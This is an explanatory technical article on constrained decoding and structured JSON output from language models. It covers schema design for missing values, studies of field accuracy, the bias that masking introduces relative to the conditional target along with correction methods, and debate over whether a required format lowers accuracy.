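Providers sometimes reject a schema, which can cancel out the benefit of the mask. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 35 documents each, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the provider's structured mode. Valid outputs fell from 107 of 210 to 77. All three providers rejected the CV schema, which has 31 fields and had produced 26 valid outputs through prompting alone. That schema accounts for most of the net loss of 30. A schema for financial reports, with 369 fields, produced no valid output either way. The providers have since released newer models, but their guides still warn that they may reject complex schemas.

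### No valid way to answer "unknown"

Suppose the plumber sends a note listing the work done, with the bill to follow next week. The company's software passes it to the model with the usual schema, which requires `total_due` to be a number. After `{"total_due":` the mask allows only a number, so the model cannot give the correct answer, which is that the note contains no total. It might instead add up prices from elsewhere in the note or write 0, which the accounting program would treat as a bill with nothing left to pay.

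OpenAI warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input has nothing to do with it, and may invent values as a result. The mistake is easy to make. In Anthropic's own example of reading an invoice, the schema requires a total amount and offers no alternative. The company can repair its schema in several ways:

| Repair | Change to the schema | Reply to the plumber's note |
|---|---|---|
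| Optional field | take `total_due` off the list of required names | `{}` |
| Null value | allow a number or null | `{"total_due": null}` |
| Separate field | also add a required `status`, either "found" or "no_total" | `{"status": "no_total", "total_due": null}` |

An empty object could mean that the note had no total or that the model overlooked it, while a null is a definite answer. Ferguson and colleagues use this difference in their scoring, counting a value as a hallucination when the correct answer is null and a missing value as an omission. The separate status field can also give a reason. It should come first, because the model writes the fields in order and would otherwise choose an amount before writing the status. OpenAI keeps the schema's order, but Anthropic moves optional fields to the end, so there the status has to be required. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tutor,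 built on OpenAI's service, that asks students questions about their essays and can attach an excerpt to each question. Every field is required, but the excerpts may be null, so the model doesn't have to quote a passage when none fits.

These repairs can exceed a service's limits. According to Anthropic, each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and AWS allows only 12 optional fields. Anthropic allows 16 nullable fields per request, so a company that wanted to allow null in all 369 fields of the financial schema would need at least 24 requests.

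A model may also ignore the exit. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four open-weight models on 300 invented restaurant orders. The schema let each model accept an order, ask for clarification or reject it on safety grounds. With the schema enforced, every output was valid. An order counted as a success only if the status, items and stated dietary needs all matched the answer key:

| Model | Valid | Successful | Accepted when it should not be |
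|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Gemma accepted an order from a customer who wrote "I'm allergic to peanuts. Get me satay noodles." Enforcement did not cause these failures. With the schema only in the prompt, Gemma wrongly accepted 45.0 per cent of orders and Llama 13.3 per cent, slightly more than with the mask. An order can fail the success score just by omitting a default size, but the last column counts only orders that the restaurant should not have carried out.

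OpenAI and Anthropic let the model depart from the schema to refuse a harmful request. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate field, outside the object that the schema describes. Anthropic marks the reply with the stop label "refusal" but still sends the code for a successful request, so a program that checks only that code may try to read the refusal as the data it asked for. More generally, whoever writes the schema can limit a model's ability to refuse.

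### Valid fields with wrong values

Several studies score the values in each field separately from the format. The largest, *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models questions about Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text, with a schema for each question. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.9 per cent of replies, but only 82.5 per cent of its values were right, and only 48.6 per cent of its replies were right in every field. Small error rates add up across fields. If a reply had four independent fields, each with an 82.5 per cent chance of being right, all four would be right 46 per cent of the time.

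The best model for each kind of source got 83.0 per cent of values right on Wikipedia, 67.2 per cent on scanned documents and 23.7 per cent on meetings. In one meeting about a new product, the participants wanted to sell to people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35". Nobody could find that error without reading the transcript. The scores somewhat understate the models' accuracy, because a value had to match the answer key exactly. "United States" counted as wrong where the key had "American", and so did a correct list in a different order. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose own model came sixth overall.

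Most of these replies came from prompting alone. When Singh and colleagues had the providers enforce the schema for three models on the meetings, the share of correct values changed by between -0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Validity still did not reach 100 per cent, rising from 86.0 to 95.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and falling from 86.9 to 80.8 per cent for GPT-5.4. The study does not explain the remaining failures, but its limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut some replies short.

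Masking improves the values more when a model's main problem is the format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The mask raised validity to 100 per cent for all five. For the smallest Llama model, the score for correct content rose from 0.77 to 0.99. Two other models had written the prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98". The mask made them write numbers, and their scores on that task rose from zero to full marks.

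The mask did not help with a request to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model, from the Qwen family, called only the search function, with or without the mask. The schema required at least one function call, so the output was valid. The small Llama model made both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." It still received full marks because Chavan's scoring checked only that the email had a body. With only 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's validity by seven percentage points, so these examples are more informative than the averages.

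References to documents are another kind of value that can look right and be wrong. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model is supposed to cite them. Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared three engines on questions about Turkish legal documents. Every reference had to follow a set format. They counted how many references pointed to a document outside the correct set, and varied how many worked examples the model saw first:

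| Model | Examples | Outlines | XGrammar | LM Format Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 0.65% | 0.61% | 0.49% |
| | 1 | 0.32% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
| | 2 | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 3.20% | 3.08% | 3.06% |
| | 1 | 0.24% | 0.53% | 0.33% |
| | 2 | 0.48% | 0.31% | 0.06% |

No engine was consistently best. Uğur and colleagues write that LM Format Enforcer had the lowest error rates throughout, but in their figures it had the highest rates for Qwen once the prompt included an example. The tests with two examples involved about 1,600 references, so the gap between 0.06 and 0.48 per cent is about seven references. For Llama, adding one example to the prompt reduced errors far more than any change of engine. The study had no runs without a mask, so it cannot show whether constrained decoding made the references more accurate. A stricter rule that allowed only the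 identifiers of the retrieved documents would have prevented the model from inventing an identifier, but not from citing the wrong document.

### Does valid output create false confidence?

Boundary makes BAML, a tool that lets a model answer freely and then extracts the data from its text. In *Structured Outputs Create False Confidence*, a post on the company's blog, Lijin argues that constrained decoding hides errors that would otherwise be noticed. Without a mask, a model given a photograph of an elephant instead of a receipt can say so. The program then finds no JSON, and somebody investigates. With a mask and a schema full of required fields, the program gets a well-formed receipt with invented contents.

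Lijin's main demonstration, a receipt for 0.46 units of bananas at 0.69 dollars each, is weaker. GPT-5.2 returned a quantity of 1 in structured mode and the correct 0.46 in a free reply. But the schema allowed fractions, so the mask did not block the right answer. Also, only the free-reply prompt asked the model to explain its reasoning first. Testing whether the format affects accuracy would need a fairer comparison. After criticism from readers, Lijin narrowed the claim to say that constrained decoding makes it easy to mistake bad outputs for good ones, not that it always produces bad outputs.

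The obvious reply is that valid output was never guaranteed to be correct. Google, like OpenAI, warns developers that values can be wrong, and its guide tells them to validate the values and prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to testing and running such models, makes the same point: "Schema fixes shape. It does not fix intent." Extracting data from free text has this problem too. Once BAML has turned a reply into an object, a wrong quantity looks as trustworthy as it would from constrained decoding. Boundary's parser also repairs broken JSON and converts values to the expected type, which hides some of the failures that Lijin wants to keep visible.

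Lijin is right about the elephant, though, and the documentation does not fully answer that point. Parsing failures used to give a rough warning that the input was unsuitable, and a schema that gives the model no way to report an error removes that warning. Lijin doubts that adding an error option fully solves the problem, because a programmer cannot foresee every problem and because a prompt that keeps mentioning errors may lead the model to report more of them. The post does not measure that second effect.

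Ordinary code can replace some of the lost warnings. Li recommends checking every order against the menu and the safety rules, and not carrying out any that fail. The company with the plumber's invoice could ask for the labour, parts, tax and deposit as separate fields, and have its own program calculate 500 + 300 + 160 - 200. If the result differs from the model's total, a clerk checks the invoice. This would catch a reply of 960.00 from a model that read the deposit correctly but failed to subtract it, but not from one that missed the deposit and gave 0 for it, because the total would then match the calculation.

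## Does blocking tokens change which valid answer the model gives?

Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but it can still change which valid output the model produces. The mask doesn't adjust for how likely the model is to finish with a valid output after each allowed token, so the model may pick a token that is probable only because of a continuation that the mask will block later.

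Suppose the company adds a category to its invoice schema and allows two values, "repairs" and "plant hire". For the plumber's invoice, the model's most likely answer is "plumbing", which is not on the list. The model gives the token "pl" a probability of 0.70, "re" 0.28 and all other tokens a total of 0.02. After "pl" it gives "umbing" 0.99 and "ant hire" 0.01, and after "re" it always writes "pairs". Without a mask, the model writes "repairs" 40 times as often as "plant hire". With a mask, it writes "plant hire" 71 per cent of the time. This happens because the mask allows "pl" as the start of "plant hire" but then blocks "umbing", so the model has to finish with "ant hire", which gives the wrong category.

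### The masked distribution and the conditional target

The conditional target is the model's own distribution over whole outputs, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled to sum to one. If P(w) is the probability that the model writes the output w without a mask, and V is the total probability of all valid outputs, the target gives each valid output

target(w) = P(w) / V.

Sampling under a mask gives it

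masked(w) = P(w) / (Z(1) × Z(2) × … × Z(n)),

where n is the number of tokens in w and Z(t), the allowed mass, is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t. V is the same for every output, so the target keeps the model's preferences between whole outputs. The allowed masses depend on the tokens already written, so masking divides different outputs by different numbers. For "repairs" the product is 0.98 × 1, and for "plant hire" it is 0.98 × 0.01. The target would give "repairs" 98 per cent and "plant hire" 2 per cent.

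Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the example of a model that writes five bits. It gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar allows only 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1, so the target gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

Under a mask, the first bit can still be 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. After a 1, the grammar allows either value for every remaining bit, so each of the 16 strings that start with 1 still has probability 1/32. After a 0, the mask blocks every 1, so the model has to write 00000.

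| String | No mask | Mask | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/2 | 1/17 |
| each of the 16 starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/17 |
| each of the 15 others | 1/32 | 0 | 0 |

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced this grammar in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and tested it on Mixtral. They asked the model for a binary string that ends with a 1. Without constraints, it complied about 90 per cent of the time, but when a mask enforced the grammar, only 30 per cent of the strings ended with a 1. The model started with 0 about as often as with 1, and after a first 0 the grammar allowed only 00000, which does not end with a 1.

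The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. In the five-bit example, the distance between the masked distribution and the target is 1/2 − 1/17, or about 0.44.

### Masking never makes a valid output less likely

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that seems to contradict this. If the rule allows the correct answer, masking cannot make that answer less likely. The formula for the masked distribution divides P(w) by the product of the allowed masses Z(t). Each Z(t) is the probability of some or all of the tokens, so it is above 0 and at most 1. Their product is also above 0 and at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make P(w) smaller. If the mask blocks any token with a positive probability on the way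 to the correct answer, at least one Z(t) is below 1 and the answer becomes more likely.

The five-bit example satisfies this inequality. For a string such as 10110, the mask never blocks anything, so every allowed mass is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. For 00000, the allowed mass is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four. The product is 1/16, so the probability rises from 1/32 to 1/2. The 15 invalid strings had a total probability of 15/32, and they all start with 0. Masking moves all of that probability to 00000, the only valid string that starts with 0. Under the target distribution, it would be spread across all 17 valid strings.

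Masking can therefore find the correct answer at least as often as unfiltered sampling without matching the target distribution. If the correct answer is 10110, both masking and unfiltered sampling find it once in 32 attempts, while the target would find it once in 17. If the correct answer is 00000, masking does best, finding it once in two attempts. The target keeps the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs, which helps only if those probabilities are good.

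Masking can also raise the probability of wrong answers, often by more than that of the correct one. In the invoice example, "repairs" rises from 0.28 to 0.29, as the inequality requires, while "plant hire" rises from 0.007 to 0.71. Greedy decoding would choose "pl" and return "plant hire" every time, and a vote among masked samples would usually return it too.

In their proof, Nguyen and colleagues also hold the prompt and any reasoning before the answer fixed, and they count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error. The inequality therefore does not apply to a company that would have accepted "The total due is 760.00." It also does not cover rules that restrict the reasoning itself. Such rules can remove good chains of thought as well as bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the rules could either raise or lower accuracy.

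The same inequality limits how far the masked distribution can be from the target. Both distributions give every valid output at least P(w), so they can differ only in how they divide the remaining probability, 1 − V. The total variation distance between them is therefore at most 1 − V. If a model writes valid output 99 per cent of the time without a mask, the distance with a mask is at most 0.01. In the five-bit example, the limit is 15/32, or about 0.47, and the actual distance is 0.44.

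Describing the format in the prompt therefore helps even when a mask enforces it, because a suitable prompt brings V close to 1. In Galeone and colleagues' masked runs, where the prompt did not mention JSON, V was close to zero and the limit gave no protection.

### How large the gap can be

Masking gives the target's probabilities at a given step exactly when all the allowed tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid output. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* and measure how far masking departs from the target in cases where they can compute the target. For Qwen3 8B, on a grammar that allowed strings of balanced brackets up to 16 characters long and nested up to three deep, the total variation distance was 0.996, so the two distributions hardly overlapped. This is an extreme case, since without a mask the model would have written a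 valid string only about once in ten million attempts. With sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON texts, the distance for the same model was between 0.17 and 0.68.

With a mask, a toy model on the same bracket grammar produced strings averaging 5.85 characters, compared with 2.77 under the target distribution, and its distance from the target was 0.418. After an opening bracket, the mask blocks the end marker until the bracket closes, so the model cannot stop where it otherwise would.

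Nie and colleagues also examined speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. The software accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on the probabilities that the two models assign to it, and it replaces the first token it rejects. The resulting text follows the same distribution as text sampled from the large model alone. Nie and colleagues prove that adding a mask to this procedure gives exact samples from the masked distribution, not from the target, so speculative decoding neither causes nor removes the bias. Across 33 combinations of model and grammar, the samples stayed within 0.007 of the masked distribution.

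### Sampling from the target

To sample from the target one token at a time, the software has to multiply each token's probability by a further number, c:

target(token) = P(token) × c(token) / Σ P(other) × c(other),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Here c(token) is the probability that the model would finish with a valid output if it wrote that token and then continued without a mask. Park and colleagues call this expected future grammaticality. Plain masking amounts to setting c to 1 for every allowed token. In the five-bit example, c is 1/16 for a first bit of 0 and 1 for a first bit of 1. Multiplying each by 1/2 gives 1/32 and 16/32, which rescale to 1/17 and 16/17, as the target requires.

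Computing c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, running the network again for each different text. Nie and colleagues prove that this is hard even for a model that ignores context. For context-free grammars in general, it is at least as hard as counting the strings of a given length that a grammar allows, which nobody knows how to do both exactly and efficiently. Practical methods therefore estimate c or correct for it afterwards.

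Rejection sampling needs no estimate. The software lets the model write whole outputs without a mask and discards invalid ones until it gets a valid one. The outputs it keeps follow the target exactly. This takes 1/V attempts on average, fewer than two in the five-bit example. Real grammars can require many more. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama 3.1 8B was asked for test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 followed the paper's grammar.

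Discarding only the last token and drawing again, the alternative to masking mentioned earlier, gives the masked distribution instead, because the software keeps the text that led to the rejected token. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) uses this faster procedure, but after finding an allowed token, its algorithm keeps drawing until it finds another. It estimates the total probability of the allowed tokens from the number of rejections and the probability of the rejected tokens, without checking the entire vocabulary. The estimate can then serve as a weight.

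Importance weights correct for the effect of masking after the model has written its outputs. The software generates several outputs under a mask and weights each one by the product of its allowed masses, which is the number by which masking divided its probability. It has already computed these masses to rescale the probabilities at each step. Suppose ten samples in the five-bit example consist of five copies of 00000 and five strings that start with 1. Each 00000 has a weight of 1/16 and each other string has a weight of 1. The five copies of 00000 then have a combined weight of 5/16 out of 85/16, or 1/17 of the total. The correction is usually less exact with few samples, and if the masked distribution is far from the target, nearly all the samples may have tiny weights.

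Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the outputs are still incomplete. It works on several partial outputs, called particles, and repeats these steps:

1. Extend: add a token to each particle under the mask.
2. Reweight: multiply each particle's weight by the allowed mass at that step.
3. Resample: draw a new set of particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

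Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but it cannot then add "age". Almost all of its probability is on blocked tokens, so the particle's weight falls sharply. Resampling will probably replace it with a copy of a particle that avoided the word "mortgage". With importance weights alone, the software would have discounted the sentence only after the model had completed it.

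Park and colleagues developed ASAp, an algorithm that uses earlier samples to adjust c. It starts with c equal to 1 for all allowed tokens, so the first sample is drawn as in plain masking. After each sample, it lowers c along the sampled text to account for the probability that the mask blocked there. If the first sample in the five-bit example is 00000, c for an initial 0 drops from 1 to 1/16, and the next sample follows the target exactly. If the first sample starts with 1, c for an initial 0 stays at 1.

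Park and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches the target in the limit, but large grammars have too many paths to explore quickly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that, after 100 SQLite scripts, the algorithm was still further from the target than plain masking.

Their own method is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one output to another. It starts with an output generated under a mask, cuts it at some position, and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts the new output with probability

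min(1, [P(new) × q(old)] / [P(old) × q(new)]),

where q(new) is the probability of proposing the new output from the old one, and q(old) the probability of the reverse proposal. V appears in both target probabilities and cancels out, so nobody has to compute it. In the simplest version, the chain rewrites the whole output each time. A move from 00000 to 10110 then has a ratio of 16, so the chain always accepts it, while it accepts the opposite move only once in 16 times. Over many steps, the chain spends 1/17 of its time at 00000.

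Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used another measure of the gap between distributions, Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit. After ten steps, the simplest version had an estimated divergence about one-fifth that of masking. Each step generates new text, so ten steps can take about ten times as much computation as generating one masked output.

The researchers also used the SQLite scripts for fuzzing, in which software modifies a set of starting inputs to search a program for bugs. Fuzzing benefits from varied starting inputs, and masking tends to reduce that variety. With 100 masked scripts as starting inputs, the fuzzer reached 28.3 per cent of the program's branches in an hour, compared with 33.7 per cent with scripts from the best Markov chain. However, that chain ended furthest from the target of the three versions they tried, so a smaller divergence did not always mean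 a more useful set of scripts.

### Does correcting the bias give better answers?

Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, separated the benefit of correcting the bias from the benefit of further checks. They used Llama 3 and 3.1 models on these tasks:

| Task | Extra check on unfinished output |
|---|---|
| Write a goal for a planning program | simulate a known correct plan and see whether it meets the goal |
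| Write Python code for data analysis | run the code so far on a test case and look for errors |
| Translate a question into SQL | check that each column belongs to the table in the query |
| Propose a drug-like molecule | check the chemical notation |

These checks are too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, so they cannot be part of the mask. Instead, the software runs them only on the existing particles and multiplies each particle's weight by its result.

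Loula and colleagues compared seven methods, with ten particles for those that use several. The first is the model without constraints, and the second adds a mask. The others also add importance weights, the extra check or resampling in different combinations, and the full method uses all three. Scores are accuracies, except for molecules, which are scored on a standard measure of drug-likeness. For weighted methods, each output counts in proportion to its weight.

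| Task | No constraint | Mask | Mask and weights | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning goals | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.419 |
| Python | 0.213 | – | – | 0.407 |
| SQL | 0.531 | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.620 |
| Molecules | 0.132 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.577 |

The Python task has no separate result for a mask because the model already wrote valid Python reliably. On SQL, the weights raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, more than the mask did. Resampling contributed almost nothing on SQL, since adding it to the mask and weights left accuracy at 0.596. A mask with only the extra check reached 0.581, and adding the weights raised that to 0.618.

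On the other tasks, most of the improvement came from the extra checks and from resampling. Once the extra check was in place, the weights made no difference on the planning and molecule tasks. Loula and colleagues call the gains from weight correction "modest" compared with those from the other components, and suggest that the bias may be milder in code-like tasks such as these than in ordinary prose. Correcting it did not significantly reduce accuracy on any task.

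Some of the extra checks use information that a user may not have, such as a correct plan or a test case. The SQL check needs only the database's list of tables and columns, which is easier to get. Loula and colleagues report that the checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token. Running ten particles also means generating ten outputs, although a server can process them together.

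The study supports aiming for the target, at least for SQL, the task where the weights brought the samples closest to the target relative to masking and improved accuracy most. But a developer with a strong model and a familiar format will probably gain more from checking what the output means than from using a more faithful sampler.

### Learning the correction in advance

Methods that use particles or Markov chains need extra computation for every request. SHIM, a system by Özgü and colleagues, moves most of this computation to a preparation stage, where it trains a small model to predict c, the probability that the output will end up valid. For each grammar, the language model first writes 1,000 outputs without a mask, and a parser labels each as valid or invalid. The small model learns to predict that label from the position in the grammar, any partly written symbol and the next token.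 During generation, the software adds the logarithm of the prediction to the score of each allowed token, which has the same effect as multiplying its probability by the predicted c. The software keeps the mask, so the output is still valid.

They tested Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for short logical formulas. The table gives the average divergence from the target and the average time per output:

| Method | Divergence | Seconds |
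|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, did almost as well as the neural network and came closer to the target than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It was also faster than masking alone, and Özgü and colleagues think this is because it leads the model away from choices that force a long ending. ASAp would have done better with more time, but the researchers stopped it after 100 samples per grammar.

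For SQL, the logistic regression reduced the divergence for three of four queries but raised it from 0.251 to 0.375 for the fourth, which was about elections and was the only one that combined tables. It took 4.8 seconds per query, compared with 3.9 for masking and about 80 for ASAp. Özgü and colleagues measured divergence and speed, but not whether the formulas or queries were correct. Loula and colleagues' results suggest that any gain in accuracy would be small. The small model also depends on the grammar and the language model, so a new schema requires another 1,000 outputs and up to five minutes of training.

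Nie and colleagues tried an estimate that needs no training. It looks one token ahead and adds up the probability of the tokens the grammar would allow next. On the bracket grammar with the toy model, this reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.359 with almost no extra computation. On three JSON schemas it increased the distance, in one case from 0.575 to 0.622, because looking one token ahead can miss a dead end further on. Exact values of c nearly eliminated the distance for the brackets, but computing them is feasible only for small or simple grammars.

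### Training the model to work under the mask

*GrammarRL*, by Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), changes the model instead of the sampler. The model generates several outputs for an input under the mask, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. The score combines the probability the copy assigns to the output given the input with the probability it assigns to the input given the output. The second probability penalises bland outputs that are likely but contain little information about the input. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely, without labelled answers.

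The copy calculates both scores without the mask. Under a mask, a token can have a probability near 1 only because the grammar blocked every other token, as with the last four bits of 00000. The unmasked probability shows that the model would not have chosen it.

Tuccio and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on three tasks. The models had to turn English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language, sort research abstracts into subjects, and find names in news text. With greedy decoding under a mask, training improved the score in all nine combinations, by 9.8 points on average on a 100-point scale. For the smallest model, they also compared it with methods that generate ten outputs:

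| Method | Glosses | Subjects | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, greedy | 0.339 | 0.386 | 0.434 |
| Importance weights | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 0.236 | – | 0.578 |
| Trained model, greedy | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |

The weighted methods here also used extra checks, such as whether a name appears in the source text. They did worse than plain greedy decoding on glosses. Such a sampler can only choose among outputs that are plausible under the original model, and a model with 1 billion parameters may give high probability to poor answers. Training can change those probabilities, but importance weights did better than training on subjects.

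Beam search, an older method that keeps the few most probable partial outputs at each step, is another strong alternative. With the untrained 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.857 on names, compared with 0.787 for the trained model under greedy decoding. It used about three times as much computation as greedy decoding in these tests. The trained model needs no extra computation per request, but it must be retrained whenever the grammar changes. It therefore suits a company with one fixed format and many requests better than an AI agent that handles new tool schemas every day.

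## Does asking for a fixed format make answers less accurate?

The format tax, as some papers call it, is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a required format instead of freely. Researchers have argued about its size and cause since 2024. The prompt may be responsible, because asking for JSON can change how the model works through the question. The mask used in constrained decoding may also be responsible, because it blocks tokens the model would otherwise have chosen. Developers need to know the cause, because turning off constrained decoding removes only the loss due to the mask.

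### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free-form answers with formatted ones on seven tasks. Three require reasoning: the GSM8K arithmetic problems; Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it tracks a series of swaps. The other four are classification tasks, including DDXPlus, in which the model picks one of 49 diseases based on a patient's description.

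The researchers asked for JSON in two ways. In the looser one, the prompt described a schema with a field for the reasoning and a field for the answer, and nothing enforced it. In the stricter one they switched on JSON mode, which forces the model to write JSON but did not make it put the reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of right answers in free text, then with the schema in the prompt, then in JSON mode:

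| Model | GSM8K | Last Letter | DDXPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 / 49.3 / 29.9 | 56.7 / 25.2 / 1.8 | 44.1 / 55.5 / 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 / 89.2 / 47.8 | 65.4 / 77.0 / 0.7 | 41.6 / 60.3 / 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7 / 48.9 / 65.4 | 70.1 / 28.0 / 7.6 | 12.0 / 23.4 / 22.6 |

JSON mode did badly on both reasoning tasks, but JSON helped all three models on the medical classification task. Tam and colleagues suspect that a strict format helps with classification because it narrows the choice of answers.

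Some of the losses came mostly from formatting errors rather than worse reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku solved 86.5 per cent of the GSM8K problems in free text and 23.4 per cent with the schema in the prompt, but 60 per cent of its JSON replies on that task were too malformed to parse. When the prompt asked for JSON without giving a schema, it solved 87.0 per cent.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's newer schema enforcement, which is full constrained decoding. Its score fell from 94.6 to 91.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 82.9 to 81.8 on Shuffled Objects, but rose from 83.1 to 86.1 on Last Letter. These differences are small compared with the variation between prompts, which had a standard deviation of up to 6.9 points. The study's largest drops in accuracy therefore come from JSON mode and from older models.

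### Why the order of the fields matters

On the Last Letter task, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every JSON-mode reply, which probably explains most of the drop in its accuracy to 1.8 per cent.

Tam and colleagues give the example of Eliza, who earns 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much after that. In a week of 45 hours she earns 460 dollars. With the reasoning first, a reply could be

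`{"reason": "40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60", "answer": 460}`

When the reason field comes first, both partial sums are already in the text by the time the model reaches the answer, and it only has to add them. If the answer field comes first, the model has to produce 460 straight after reading the question, without a chain of thought. The explanation it writes afterwards can't change the number and will tend to justify it, because the model predicts the explanation from text that already contains the number. Putting the answer first is an easy mistake to miss because most programs that read JSON ignore the order of the fields.

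A schema with no reasoning field has the same effect, and Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues showed in *CRANE* (2025) that it limits what a model can compute. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token. If the grammar allows only a finite list of outputs, such as the letters A to D, the maximum output length is fixed too, so the model must get from question to answer in a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the question is. *CRANE* proves that such a model can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of reasonable size and fixed depth can solve. Computer scientists believe that many problems lie outside this class, including tracking an arbitrarily long series of swaps among five objects. A chain of thought removes the limit because the model reads back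 each token it writes, so a longer chain gives it more steps.

The theorem concerns questions of unlimited length, so it does not predict how many points a model will lose on a puzzle with a handful of swaps. It also does not cover a schema with a free-text reasoning field before the answer, because that grammar allows infinitely many outputs. If such a schema still lowers accuracy, the cause must be something else.

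### The objection that the prompts were unequal

Kurt rejected the study's conclusion outright in *Say What You Mean*, a reply written for .txt, which published it in November 2024. The company develops the Outlines library, so it has a commercial interest in constrained decoding.

Kurt's main objection was to the prompts. The free-text prompt specified that the reply should give the reasoning first and then "The final answer is". A JSON-mode prompt for the same task instructed the model to "use the tool" but didn't mention JSON, the fields or any particular tool, so even a person could not have guessed the format from it.

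The scoring was also unusual because Tam and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku read each reply and extract the answer. The free-text results therefore depended on a second model. Kurt regraded one set of their recorded Llama replies to Last Letter. The score was 35 per cent with a search for the exact wording specified in the prompt, 57 with Claude's reading, and 61 with a few looser search patterns. The looser patterns accepted replies such as "AAA R", which an ordinary program expecting four letters would have rejected.

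Kurt then repeated the three reasoning tasks with Llama 3 8B and new prompts:

| Task | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77% | 78% |
| Last Letter | 73% | 77% |
| Shuffled Objects | 41% | 44% |

For Last Letter, both figures come from the same JSON prompt, which included a worked example with the reasoning before the answer. The test has 150 questions, so the gain of 4 points is about six questions. This gain casts doubt on the claim that a mask ruins reasoning, but it is too small to support Kurt's claim that a mask improves results in every case. It also doesn't show whether asking for JSON in the prompt affects accuracy. Without a mask, accuracy was 73 per cent with the JSON prompt and 66 per cent with a prose prompt, but the prompts differed in more than the format.

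### Separating the prompt from the mask

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, April 2026) reports a much larger comparison. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had earlier helped develop the methods that correct a mask's bias, so they had little to gain from finding that the mask was a minor problem.

The study covers six open-weight models and four commercial ones. They answered 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic), first in free form and then in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The prompts explained each format with its grammar, two worked examples or both. Each prompt ran with and without a mask. The formats had a place for reasoning before the answer, and a right answer counted even if its format was wrong.

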